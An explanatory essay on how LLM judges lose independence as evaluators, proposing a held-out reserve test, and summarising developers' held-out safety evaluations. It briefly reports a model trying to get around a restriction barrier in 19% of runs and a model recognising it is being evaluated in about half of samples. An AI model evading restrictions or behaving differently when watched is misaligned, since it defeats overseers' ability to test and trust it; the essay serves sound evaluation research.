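Even an unrelated judge can lose its independence if developers build judges like it into their products. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes this process in systems that search for documents and write answers from them. Researchers first confirm that an LLM judge agrees with human assessors on current systems. Developers then find the same kind of judge useful as a component, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve. But the judge now grades systems that have already removed whatever it would have marked down, and nobody has checked its agreement with people on systems of that kind.

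Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-search formula. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of its quality.

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, extends it to the usual remedies, because developers can train a system against a panel of judges, varied prompts or judges from several families just as easily as against one judge. Dietz concludes that each cycle of evaluation needs fresh human judgments on current systems. She also recommends breaking relevance into narrow questions and basing them on material that a language model could not have guessed from the query, such as lists of facts compiled by people, though she concedes that such material is getting harder for people to produce.

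Dietz makes an argument and cites earlier experiments but does not measure how fast a judge loses its value across a whole field. The argument is strongest for public judges that every developer can copy. A private judge whose verdicts the evaluator never shares is harder to build into a system, although a similar public model may share many of its preferences.

### A test for erosion

Developers can measure how much their main evaluator has lost its independence by following two gaps over time:

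1. They save the first version of the generator and further checkpoints at planned intervals.
2. They run every checkpoint on the development cases and on reserve cases from the same random pool.
3. The development judge scores both sets, and the reserve evaluator scores the outputs on the reserve cases.
4. Someone outside the development team keeps all the reserve scores. Human raters see the outputs of all checkpoints in random order, without labels, so that a change in their strictness does not look like a change in quality.
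5. At the end, the team tests whether either gap has grown since the first checkpoint.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 development cases and 400 reserve cases:

| Checkpoint | Development judge, development cases | Development judge, reserve cases | Human raters, reserve cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| Round 20 | 70% | 68% | 64% |
| Round 40 | 80% | 74% | 65% |

The gap between the first two columns estimates sampling error and has grown from zero to six points. The gap between the last two columns estimates judge error and has grown from two points to nine. Only the growth is evidence of erosion, because a judge that has always scored two points higher than the raters has not become less accurate.

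For the judge error, the team can compare verdicts case by case. If the difference between judge and raters has changed by one verdict on a quarter of the cases, the change in the gap has a margin of about 4.9 points at 95% confidence, so a rise of seven points is clear evidence that the gap has grown. The sampling error is harder to estimate precisely because it involves comparing different sets of cases. If 30% of the development judge's verdicts changed between the first and last checkpoints, the margin is about six points, and the observed rise of six could be due to chance.

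A growing gap can have other causes. For example, if the raters cannot tell good outputs from excellent ones, their scores will level off while quality continues to rise. Experts can help distinguish this from overfitting by closely examining a sample of the disputed cases.

The result has to stay hidden until development ends. If the team looks at the gap after round 20 and changes course, it has used the reserve once more. A team that wants early warnings can have the outside person raise an alarm when the gap passes a set limit and count each check as a pass-or-fail reply.

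### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes several tests that OpenAI kept apart from training. In its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also held out the attackers in its multi-turn conversation tests. It waited until training was complete to build two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In one of them, Astra tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

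A test built after a model was trained cannot have shaped that model, so the test's results are better evidence than scores from an old benchmark. The test remains an independent check only on that model, because developers can use what they learn from the results to train the next one.

The same document describes evaluations that have guided development. OpenAI writes that its simulated conversations about mental health "have enabled continued improvements in safety performance". It built several benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A higher score on these tests therefore partly reflects fixes for known problems. OpenAI also compares benchmarks with other held-out evaluations, and it found that gains on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, predicted gains on those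 evaluations much better than gains on older versions of HealthBench did.

Keeping a test secret doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test. If a model reasons about how it will be graded during an evaluation, OpenAI suggests treating that evaluation much like one the model saw in training. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

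Google also partly separates testers from developers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, the specialists who attack the model by hand work outside the development team but pass high-level findings back to it. The developers therefore still get feedback from these tests, but in limited detail.

A pilot that Google announced in August 2026 goes further. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment. Google could not see the outside evaluators' prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. Hiding the prompts protects the test questions from leaking into training data, but it does not by itself limit how often a developer may receive scores on them.

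### What a reserve costs

The generator can't learn from the cases in the reserve. If a safety team has 2,000 difficult prompts and sets aside 738, it gives up more than a third of its opportunities to find and correct faults. The team may also discover a serious fault when it tests the generator on the reserve. It should fix the fault, but it then needs new cases to show that the fix works more generally.

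Human ratings also slow development. If three people rate each of 738 outputs and each rating takes ten minutes, rating one checkpoint takes 369 hours of work. Teams can reduce this by having people rate only the first and last checkpoints, but then they won't know when a problem began.

A generator can overfit human raters too. Raters may prefer confident or attractive answers to correct ones, and developers who revise their system after every round of ratings will learn these preferences. The University of New Hampshire page describes human judgment as external to the optimization loop, but this is true only while the developers keep it there. Replacing the raters helps with errors particular to them but does little about errors most people make. To support a claim about correctness, the final raters need the time and expertise to check the answers, and they should not have rated earlier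 versions.

Developers can still get some value from a used reserve by moving its cases into the feedback set, where the generator may learn from them in full. They can collect a new reserve for the next release.
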